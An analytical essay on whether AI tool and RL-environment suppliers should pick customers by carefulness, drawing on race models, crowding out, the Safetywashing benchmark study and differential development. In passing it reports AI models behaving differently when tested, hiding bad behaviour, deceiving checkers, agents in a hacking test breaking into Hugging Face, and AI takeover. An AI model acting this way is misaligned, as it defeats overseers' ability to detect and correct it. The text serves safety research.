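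A supplier that helps the team in second place can therefore increase the risk of disaster. Suppose Cinder is ahead of Alder by 0.3. Help that adds 0.2 to Alder's capability narrows the gap to 0.1 and doubles the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 percent. Help that adds 0.6 puts Alder ahead by 0.3 and returns the risk to 40 percent, so the supplier must add more than 0.6 to reduce the risk. By contrast, any amount of help to the team already ahead reduces it.

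#### Rivalry, number of teams and information

The model's formulas give the chance of disaster in each situation. These are the results when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the outcome safer, because teams that mind losing less have less reason to cut corners. More teams usually make it more dangerous, and a supplier may in effect add a team to the race by helping a distant competitor become a serious one. Gan gets a similar result with a different model, in which the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

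There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

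Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, qualify this result. They note that in Armstrong and colleagues' race everyone chooses once, so nobody can watch a rival and respond. In their own model, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good. If the danger is high enough and each firm sees at once when the other stops, the other stops too when one does, which limits how far the technology goes. If the news travels too slowly, both firms can keep racing forever, each because the other does, and disaster becomes certain. But at intermediate levels of trust, faster news can do harm, because each firm then prefers to wait for the other to stop first. Learning that a rival has stopped can therefore have the opposite effect from learning that a rival is strong.

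A supplier's exclusive deal with a developer can hide what that developer is able to do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

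#### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Every team has the same enmity towards every other team, information is either perfect or absent, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The model also covers only the equilibrium, not how teams reach it.

The model's most important omission for customer selection is any lasting difference in carefulness between teams. All the teams want the same things, so a team is careless only when its position in the race makes it so. In Cinder's place, Alder would behave exactly as Cinder did. In the earlier formula, a and b are therefore equal, and raising p gains nothing. A supplier that backs Alder is betting on a difference that the model excludes by assumption.

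#### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence from a game played by pairs of people. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

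The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Exploratory analysis showed that players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when behind than when ahead.

If developers behave like these players, helping Alder overtake Cinder would make Alder safer and Cinder more reckless, lowering a and raising b. However, the evidence that position affects players' behaviour is weaker than the evidence that they copy their opponents. In the detailed analysis, the tendency of players to take less risk when ahead was statistically significant in one version of the model (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The players were also risking only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe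 would harm everyone.

### When one developer really is more careful

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to a formal test of backing a safety-focused developer. In its model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. An outside party can cut the price of computing power for one developer.

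Higher performance can make a given level of safety more expensive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying an aligned AI system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. In the model, a number θ measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. The tax is large when θ is high, but when θ is low or negative, safety and performance go together, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe.

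If the developers are identical and the safety tax is heavy enough, lowering the price of inputs for everyone increases the risk, because performance grows faster than the developers' ability to make it safe. If the tax is light, the lower price reduces the risk.

Jensen and colleagues model the careful developer as one that knows how hard safety is, and the other as one that thinks it is easier than it is. If the overconfident developer is wrong by a wide margin, it is better to subsidise the careful one. If the two are more alike, subsidising the careful one often makes the outcome less safe. This result is awkward for suppliers because real developers may differ only moderately, and outsiders find the difference hard to judge.

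The result also depends on why one developer is more careful. If both agree about how hard safety is, but the careful one believes a disaster would be worse, then under many assumptions it is better to subsidise the less careful one. Subsidising the careful developer leads its rival to cut precautions to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to offset the added risk. When the less careful developer gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure and can take more precautions, while the careful one doesn't cut its own much in response.

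The finding in favour of a much more careful developer also depends on who can cause a disaster. It holds when only the winner's system is dangerous, but fails when every developer's system adds its own risk, because a careful leader doesn't stop a careless runner-up from causing a catastrophe. The formula with p, a and b covers the second case only if b − a includes the effects of what the losers do.

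Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to any one developer can make a safe outcome almost certain. The developer's rivals can no longer compete in practice, so it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. But unless the safety tax is too low, a small subsidy increases the risk, and only a large one reduces it. A company like Fellgate can offer only a small advantage, while a cloud company could offer a much larger one. Jensen and colleagues cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example of existing special terms.

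It may be better to favour the most productive developer than the most careful one. Where safety is moderately expensive, subsidising the more productive developer works best, because it widens that developer's lead and reduces the competitive pressure on it. Where safety is very expensive, the best policy in one example is to subsidise nobody.

These findings come from computer calculations with chosen values, not mathematical proofs. The developers in the model value safety only because a disaster would make them lose the prize or suffer other losses. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared purely about safety would behave differently. If Alder would give up the prize to avoid a disaster, the case for helping it is stronger than their results suggest.

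### What a lead can buy

A lead helps only if the developer uses it well, and extra time helps more at some stages than at others. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering behind AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Progress speeds up in the model, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

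In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. A year of this research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at each later level by about 64 percent. So extra safety work does the most good when developers finish it before the last few months. A supplier of safety tools would do better to help Alder early than to wait until its models are dangerous.

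The gain from one developer slowing down is modest. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three developers race at full speed. In the model, if all three took one month longer, the chance would fall to about 73 percent. If only one did, it would fall to a little over 74 percent, because the rivals' systems would be as dangerous as before. If a common rule bound all three to their best joint pace, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent.

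Rivals may change their pace in response to one developer's restraint. In the model, they slow down slightly if the commercial prize is large enough compared with what they would earn anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. The 75 percent is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is useful for comparing policies but is not a forecast. Still, the comparison suggests that a careful leader may do more good by helping to establish a rule that binds everyone than by using its own lead to work on safety.

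### Does outside safety work free money for racing?

The help discussed so far adds capability. Selling Alder safety work instead, such as Fellgate's tasks for finding faults in code, may not avoid the trouble with races, because developers already pay for some safety work for business reasons. A model that behaves badly loses customers and can lead to lawsuits or new laws. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the profit motive for safety depends on market demand or fear of costly regulation, and that fierce competition may distort the calculation.

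A developer that wants to maximize profit will keep spending on safety until another dollar spent there earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. Outside safety work then replaces work the developer would have paid for anyway, which economists call crowding out.

Suppose a developer has $100 million and the best commercial split is $10 million for safety and $90 million for capabilities. A charity then donates safety work worth $5 million, so the developer has $105 million in resources. If it still wants a tenth of the total to go to safety, it needs $10.5 million of safety work and will pay for only $5.5 million of that itself. The donation has increased safety work by $0.5 million and capabilities work by $4.5 million.

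A $20 million donation of safety research would have a different effect. With a total of $120 million, the developer would choose to put only $12 million into safety, but it can't turn the donated research back into cash. It would stop paying for safety and put all $100 million of its own money into capabilities. Safety and capabilities would each rise by $10 million. Once outside safety work exceeds what the developer would have bought, the developer can't offset the excess by cutting its own safety spending.

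Crowding out works differently for a company that sells its products. If Fellgate charges full price for safety tasks that Cinder would have bought elsewhere, the sale gives Cinder neither more safety nor more money for racing. Cinder would have extra money to spend on racing only if Fellgate gave it a discount.

This complicates the idea that a supplier should sell pure safety products to everyone. If a product mainly saves the customer money, a discount on it is a cash gift, and Fellgate would rather give cash to Alder than to Cinder. Commercially useful published research also saves money for every developer that uses it. The savings may be tiny, though. A saving of $5 million is less than 0.03 percent of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026.

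#### Where crowding out fails

The argument applies best to work that protects a developer's business, and much less to work on severe risks that customers don't notice, such as a future model deceiving the people checking it. Developers are also less likely to pay for highly theoretical work that may not be useful for years.

It can matter who does even ordinary safety work. Someone who only wants a better score on a safety test may train a model to hide its bad behaviour, while someone who worries about severe risks is more likely to notice the problem and insist on fixing it. Fellgate's tasks might therefore be better than the ones Cinder would otherwise buy, even though they cost the same.

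Some developers may also spend more on safety than makes commercial sense. If Alder does, it might use some of the money it saves on further safety work. This is another reason the choice of customer matters, provided the supplier has judged Alder correctly.

Developers' commercial incentives can also change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. After an incident like that, developers have a stronger commercial reason to pay for security and better-behaved models. They will then buy more safety work themselves, so similar work by outsiders will add less.

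#### Speeding up in response to safety

Developers can also respond to better safety work by racing faster, much as some drivers take more risks in safer cars. Gan tests this by making safety research 25 percent more productive. If the developers kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

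In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite response. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety improves at a steady rate that neither controls. There is no danger as long as capabilities stay below the level that safety research can handle. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms that keep pace with safety can advance faster and earn more without risk. But racing can still be an equilibrium, however fast safety improves.

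The models differ because Gan's developers choose one speed and keep it, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh's model also excludes crowding out, since nothing the firms do affects how fast safety improves. *notes on risk compensation* sensibly warns that a model containing only this kind of response isn't realistic for any field. Neither theory gives a supplier much reason to assume that developers will cancel all the benefit of safety work.

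### Would fewer failures mean less regulation?

A more troubling argument is that successful safety work can do harm. When AI systems fail in public, companies, governments and voters take the risks more seriously and put more effort into safety. That effort reduces failures, so people worry less and the effort declines. Outside work that prevents failures may only make the effort decline sooner.

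People's caution depends on the failures they see, which may be a poor guide to danger. A model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested gives no warning. If the failures that would have led to a treaty or a strict law never happen, people may remain complacent until a system is so capable that they can't recover from its first serious failure.

How much this matters depends on how capable AI is. While systems are too weak to take over even without special precautions, their failures may hurt people, but the world can learn from them. Once systems could take over unless restrained, suppressing failures becomes essential. If they become capable enough to defeat any restraint, they have to be trustworthy already. The argument therefore applies mainly to the first period, and it doesn't apply to research that will be useful only later. Nobody knows exactly when the first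 period will end, so it would be reckless to hold back a safety product until the last moment.

Warnings also may not lead to strong laws. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, the American companies signed a voluntary accord that leaves them free to develop as fast as they like. Larger failures might produce a larger response, but they would also harm more people. A supplier that withholds safety work in the hope that failures will bring stronger laws accepts a definite harm for a political benefit that may not come.

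#### Better safety work can make warnings clearer

People who build or study safety-related RL environments have a good reply to the argument about warnings. If a model lies to its users and its developer has never trained it on honesty, the developer can blame the missing training and promise to add some next time. That excuse no longer works if the model still lies after thorough training on well-designed tasks. Such training may leave fewer failures, but each one is better evidence of how hard the problem is.

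Better behaviour also makes deliberate misbehaviour easier to recognise. Current models often write insecure code by mistake, so an insecure program is weak evidence that a model is trying to cause harm. If training on Fellgate's tasks made such mistakes rare, the same program would be much stronger evidence. With fewer false alarms, developers could also set their monitoring software to flag smaller signs of trouble.

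Researchers can show the public what can go wrong without waiting for an accident to hurt someone. They can train one model with the safety tasks and another without them, then publish how the second behaves in a controlled experiment. Governments may take a laboratory result less seriously than a break-in at a real company, so experiments can replace only some of the pressure that public failures create.

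## Whether the product advances safety or capabilities

Refusing to supply a careless developer makes most sense for products that add capability, so a supplier choosing its customers has to know whether its product mainly advances safety or capabilities.

### Matching products to customers

| Product | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| General capability input, such as computing power or a programming simulator | Sell if a stronger careful developer is worth a closer race | Refuse, if substitutes are poor |
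| Dual-use tool, such as fault-finding tasks or interpretability software | Usually sell | Sell only if the safety gain is large |
| Safety-only service, such as a security fix or a test for dangerous capabilities | Sell | Sell |

Suppliers are most likely to get the bottom right cell wrong. Suppose a security company finds a flaw that would let a thief copy Cinder's best model. If the company withholds the fix, Cinder will keep training at the same speed, and whoever steals the model may be even more careless than Cinder. If an evaluator refuses to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, Cinder will probably launch it anyway, knowing less about what it can do.

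There are exceptions. If a law or a large customer requires the test, refusing to run it might delay the launch. A clean result can also give false comfort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A careless developer may still advertise a pass as proof of safety. The evaluator can reduce this danger by controlling how Cinder describes the result.

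Most products belong in the middle row, as Fellgate's fault-finding tasks do. For example, interpretability software can show a developer why its model gives deceptive answers and why it is bad at arithmetic.

### A break-even condition

Let s be the safety progress that a sale causes and c the capability progress it causes. Let λ (lambda) be the harm done by one unit of capability progress, relative to the benefit of one unit of safety progress. The sale reduces risk when

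s > λc.

Suppose the fault-finding tasks have s = 3 and c = 2. The harm, λc, is 2 if λ is 1, so the sale helps, but it rises to 4 if λ is 2, so the sale does damage. Two founders who agree about everything the product does can therefore disagree about selling it if one thinks λ is below 1.5 and the other thinks it is above.

All three numbers can vary with the customer. If λ is 1 for Alder and 2 for Cinder, Fellgate should sell the tasks only to Alder. But Cinder does little safety work of its own, so the same product may improve its safety more. If s is 5 for Cinder, selling to Cinder helps too, because 5 is more than 4.

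The numbers also have to allow for what the customer would otherwise buy. If a rival's product would bring s′ and c′, the condition becomes

s − s′ > λ(c − c′).

Suppose the rival sells sloppier tasks, with s′ = 1 and c′ = 2. Fellgate's sale then adds 2 units of safety and no capability, so it helps whatever λ is. If the rival's tasks are nearly pure safety work, with s′ = 2.5 and c′ = 0.5, Fellgate's sale adds only 0.5 units of safety and 1.5 of capability, so it does harm if λ is above a third. Replaceability can therefore make a good sale harmful, as well as reduce its effect.

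### How much harm does capability progress do?

Advancing capabilities counts against a product because safety work takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues that humanity fails if, at any stage, it lacks the time to make sure the next stage's AI won't destroy it.

A simple model gives a value for λ. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when capability progress reaches a fixed total, and that everyone else produces R units of safety for each unit of capability. A product that adds s units of safety and c units of capability brings the danger closer, so the world loses the Rc units of safety work that others would have done in the meantime. The net gain in safety is s − Rc, so λ equals R. If R is 0.5, the fault-finding tasks add 3 units of safety and lose 1.

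By this standard, a product helps if it advances safety more, relative to capabilities, than the rest of the field does. That is easy to achieve if the field does little safety work. But if the field is so far behind on safety that it will never do enough, doing better than average won't change the outcome.

The model also treats all safety work as interchangeable, and *a note about differential technological development* rejects this. In its example, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working at once can share 900 of those years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years, however many people join. If advanced AI is 26 years away, a project that completes all 900 shareable years but brings AI two years closer is a disaster, because it leaves only 24 years for the four 25-year lines of work.

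On these assumptions, even a product that supplies nine tenths of all the safety work needed can do more harm than good. But if advanced AI were 40 years away, losing the same two years would do no harm, because there would still be time to finish all the safety work. λ depends on how much slack there is, which nobody knows.

Readers of *a note about differential technological development* reasonably objected that engineering often goes much faster when more people join, as it does in wartime, and that safety may turn out to be more like engineering than like mathematics. They also objected that building advanced AI may involve steps that nobody can hurry, in which case helping with the other steps doesn't bring it closer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the note added that people can reach any conclusion about such a trade-off and will want to conclude that their own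 work is good on net, a temptation that a supplier choosing its own λ also has.

Measuring s and c is also hard. A developer trains each model on material from many sources and rarely tells a supplier what its share contributed. Safety has no agreed unit, and in practice people rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. A more basic problem is that a safety benchmark may be measuring capability.

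### The *Safetywashing* study

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Center for AI Safety and published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It defined safetywashing as presenting capability progress as safety progress, and examined which safety benchmarks make this easy.

They began with 27 base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which have been further trained to follow instructions. All were publicly downloadable, and they ranged in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

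The team then gave each model a single capability score, in these steps:

1. They tested each model on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense.
2. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of the 12 results along which the models differed most.
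4. They took each model's position along that mix as its capability score.

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among chat models and 78 percent among base models. The best chat model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, and the small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. Where necessary, they reversed the safety scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They called any correlation under 40 percent low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

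These are some of the results for chat models:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI more capable than its supervisors | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Same | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resisting text chosen to fool models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
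| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Same | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

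Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Replacing the capability score with an estimate of the computing power used in training, which was available for 21 of the chat models, gave similar results. QuALITY's correlation with computing power was 91.6 percent. A developer could therefore improve its results on many safety benchmarks just by training a bigger model.

Benchmarks on the same subject could give opposite results. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both concern attempts to fool a model, but ANLI scores rose with capability and resistance to jailbreaks didn't. In the bias benchmark BBQ, scores on questions with too little information to answer had a correlation of −37.3 percent with capability, while scores on versions that supplied the missing facts had a correlation of 76.8 percent. BBQ includes the versions with the missing facts only as a comparison, but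 Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure.

Calibration shows how the choice of formula can cause the problem. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. A common measure called the Brier score, where lower is better, adds together two terms:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Suppose one model always reports 100 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A second model always reports 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time, so its calibration is perfect, but its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The overconfident model gets the better (lower) score because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure that used only the calibration term had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

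#### What a supplier can learn from it

A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as models become more capable. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, the researchers' own forum summary of the study, concludes that safety researchers should leave such properties to capability researchers and work on problems that bigger models don't solve. In the break-even condition, a product that improves such a property has a small s, because the developer would soon have got most of the benefit without it.

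The correlations don't measure s or c directly, though. They compare different models, whereas Fellgate wants to know what its product does to one model. A correlation between honesty and capability across 26 models, whether positive or zero, doesn't show whether training a model on honesty tasks makes it more capable.

A controlled experiment would be better evidence. Fellgate could take two copies of a model, train one on the fault-finding tasks and the other on the same amount of ordinary programming tasks, and test both for safety and capability. Ren and colleagues agree that holding the model constant can help, but warn that researchers have often dropped such practices once a benchmark became popular. A supplier running its own experiment could still hold the model constant.

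### What later studies found

The models tested in *Safetywashing* are now far behind the frontier, so the exact percentages are out of date. The paper predicted that some would change. It noted that TruthfulQA had been less closely tied to capability among weaker models, and predicted a similar shift for sycophancy.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study on the newest frontier models, but several later studies are relevant. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3 percent) but negatively with honesty (−59.9 percent). *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak link between a model's general capability and its inclination to misuse dangerous tools. These results support the claim that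 some safety properties don't improve automatically with capability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models, and grouped the rest by what each claims to measure. Two benchmarks that both measure bias, for example, should rank models in a similar order.

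Bias benchmarks often had correlations with one another that were close to zero or negative, as did benchmarks of refusal to do harmful things and benchmarks of recognising unsafe content. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

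Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ's accuracy score is more like a test of reasoning than of bias. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. This matters because accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

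A smaller study gives some evidence that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested about 40 models for blackmail, leaking and jailbreaks, and found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests had different safety scores depending on who made them. The comparison can't show what those developers did differently, and it included only a few models from each.

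It is still unclear whether more capable models are more or less safe overall. In the same study, more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail or leak among the first 21 models (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the group grew to 40. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early signs from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more.

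A strong link between capability and danger needn't be a flaw in a benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people can reasonably judge GPT-5 more dangerous than GPT-2, because GPT-5 knows enough to help design a weapon. WMDP's −87.5 percent reflects the same fact. A supplier whose product removes such knowledge works against this trend, so s may be large.

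### Why a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good

A benchmark that scored models at random would not correlate with capability, but it would measure nothing. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. Researchers have since found several less obvious ways a benchmark can look independent of capability and still mislead a buyer.

A scoring rule can reward a useless strategy. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program labelling every record "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97 percent of the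 harmless records safe but scored only 0.702.

A model can also score well on safety because it is incompetent. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for being safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm result of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of harmless records as harmless. If a supplier's training made that model better at following instructions, the model's safety score might fall even if it attempted no more harmful tasks than before.

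Small samples can produce strong correlations by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and recognising harmless records, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The choice of measure also matters. On R-Judge, a score that counts both kinds of mistake had a correlation of +0.71 with the knowledge test MMLU, while the share of harmless records recognised had a correlation of only +0.16.

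Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared format was a better predictor of similar rankings than a shared subject. Benchmarks marked by another AI model tended to produce similar rankings, whatever they were supposed to measure. A benchmark's low correlation with multiple-choice capability tests may therefore be partly due to how it is marked.

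Even so, weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad. Safety covers many things, and a model that refuses dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones, as Desai and colleagues found. Fellgate should therefore use more than one kind of test for the specific behaviour its product is meant to change, and check capability separately.

### What do safety-related RL environments teach?

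People who work on AI safety disagree about whether selling RL environments like Fellgate's fault-finding tasks is good for the world. Defenders mainly argue that good environments can make models lie less and take fewer unauthorised actions, which would also make monitoring easier and warning signs clearer.

Defenders also expect better-behaved models to be more useful for safety research. Safety researchers often can't check a result by seeing whether a score went up, as capability researchers usually can, so a model that flatters them does more damage. Honesty training might therefore help safety research more than capability research. Some defenders also think that good behaviour learned in these environments will partly carry over to more serious situations, though they are unsure how much.

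Critics reply that most environments sold as safety products will just make models more helpful and serve as general training data that advances capabilities. They give the example of an environment that teaches a model to navigate Wikipedia. The seller could call it a safety product because it reduces hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact. But the model also learns to search, read and combine information, skills that are useful for almost any task.

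The critics are probably right about Wikipedia. The *Safetywashing* study found a 56.7 percent correlation between chat models' capability and their ability to spot hallucinations on the HaluEval benchmark. Hallucinations also annoy paying customers, so developers have a strong reason to reduce them without a safety-minded supplier's help. Therefore, s is probably small and c substantial.

Lying is a better target. The results for sycophancy and for *The MASK Benchmark* suggest that making models more capable doesn't make them honest, at least for the models tested. An environment that reduced lying would therefore add something that scale alone didn't. This doesn't determine c, however, because if the honesty tasks consist of hard programming jobs, the model may also learn a lot of programming.

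Task design can reduce this side effect. Suppose Fellgate builds programming tasks that are impossible because a necessary file is missing, and rewards the model for reporting this instead of claiming to have finished. It could mix these with tasks the model already does reliably, so that the model can't score well by always giving up. This training should teach honest reporting without adding much programming skill. Capabilities would probably still improve somewhat, because an agent that reports its failures is easier to use for every purpose, including AI research.

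Much of the disagreement is about what suppliers will build. Critics accept that some environments, such as those that train a model to monitor other models, might be worthwhile, and defenders don't claim that every product described as "safety" helps. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the environments on sale resemble the missing-file tasks and how many resemble the Wikipedia one. The critics' guess about the typical product seems more plausible because buyers pay for helpfulness, but that's a reason to choose products carefully and doesn't show that Fellgate should sell none.

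### Sorting capabilities into risky and helpful

So far c has counted every capability as equally harmful. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, by the research group Forethought, proposes distinguishing between more and less dangerous ones. Forethought considers the ability to do AI research and development the most worrying, because AI that can improve AI could advance extremely fast and leave people little time to respond. It also wants to restrict AI that could help design pathogens.

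At the other end of the scale, Forethought lists capabilities that would help society cope with fast change:

- forecasting what is coming, including the next AI capabilities
- analysing policies and their likely effects
- reasoning through ethical questions, such as how to treat digital minds
- finding trades and treaties that benefit both sides
- teaching decision-makers quickly about new developments.

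Under the proposal, an international AI project would have a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at the dangerous capabilities. Companies could keep developing other capabilities, and governments would encourage the helpful ones with grants, prizes or promises to buy them once they existed. Forethought calls the note work in progress.

This sorting changes the table at the start of this section. The programming simulator belongs in the worst category, since long programming jobs are a large part of AI research. But an environment for practising forecasting or negotiation might be worth selling to everyone. Forethought argues that some capabilities benefit you even when your adversary has them, such as the ability to find treaties both countries would want to sign. If that is right, Fellgate could justifiably sell negotiation tasks to Cinder.

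According to Forethought, the two main difficulties are that the restrictions might miss some dangerous capability and that somebody might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things. A reader added that it would be hard to define clearly which AI can meaningfully do AI research by itself. On the problem of definition, Forethought argues that fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form of it, and that only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs. A supplier would have to predict what a model will learn from its product, though it wouldn't need a legal definition.

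That prediction is the weak point, according to *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, which criticises proposals to speed up the skills AI would need for safety research, such as philosophical reasoning and judgement on questions with no checkable answer. The post argues that lacking those skills also holds AI back in capability research. A product that supplies them would help with both kinds of research, and leave less time for slow work such as negotiating a pause or developing ways to verify one.

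According to the post, developers also probably can't improve a narrow skill in a language model without improving others. Training on logic puzzles has improved results on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to "think step by step" looked like a harmless trick for getting better answers, yet the idea led towards today's reasoning models. Forethought hopes for narrow superhuman skill like that of computers in chess and Go, but a chess program can only play chess, while a language model trained to forecast can still write code.

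Another objection is that a lack of skill may not be what stops people from handing safety research over to AI. They would also need to trust the AI, and current models still flatter and deceive. Wei Dai, whose proposal to improve AI's strategic judgement the post discusses, concedes that better strategy could help an AI take over if it isn't on humanity's side. The post concludes that working directly on trustworthiness is a safer choice, though it accepts that this work can also advance capabilities.

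Some people answer that outsiders are unlikely to speed up AI noticeably because developers already spend so much on it. The post replies that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that outsiders can easily improve the helpful skills. If developers have overlooked an easy way to make models reason better about philosophy, they may also have overlooked its use in AI research. Forethought, by contrast, is willing to accept slightly more danger from risky capabilities in return for large gains in helpful ones.

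Evidence could settle part of this dispute. The post says its view would be worth reconsidering if someone showed a method that improved a narrow skill in a language model but didn't work for other skills. Fellgate could look for such a case by training a model on forecasting tasks and checking whether it also got better at AI research tasks. If only the forecasts improved, selling the environment to both Alder and Cinder would be much easier to defend.

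## Why safety efforts are accused of advancing capabilities

Critics who say that safety work advances capabilities can mean four different things:

- A technique developed for safety makes models more useful.
- An organisation founded for safety joins the race.
- A test meant to measure danger becomes a target for training.
- The word "safety" brings a developer recruits, money and tolerance.

Fellgate could face all four accusations. Its fault-finding tasks also teach programming, and Alder may end up racing as hard as Cinder. Cinder could use Fellgate's tests to decide which training methods to keep. Alder could tell recruits that a supplier with high standards had chosen to work with it.

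### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

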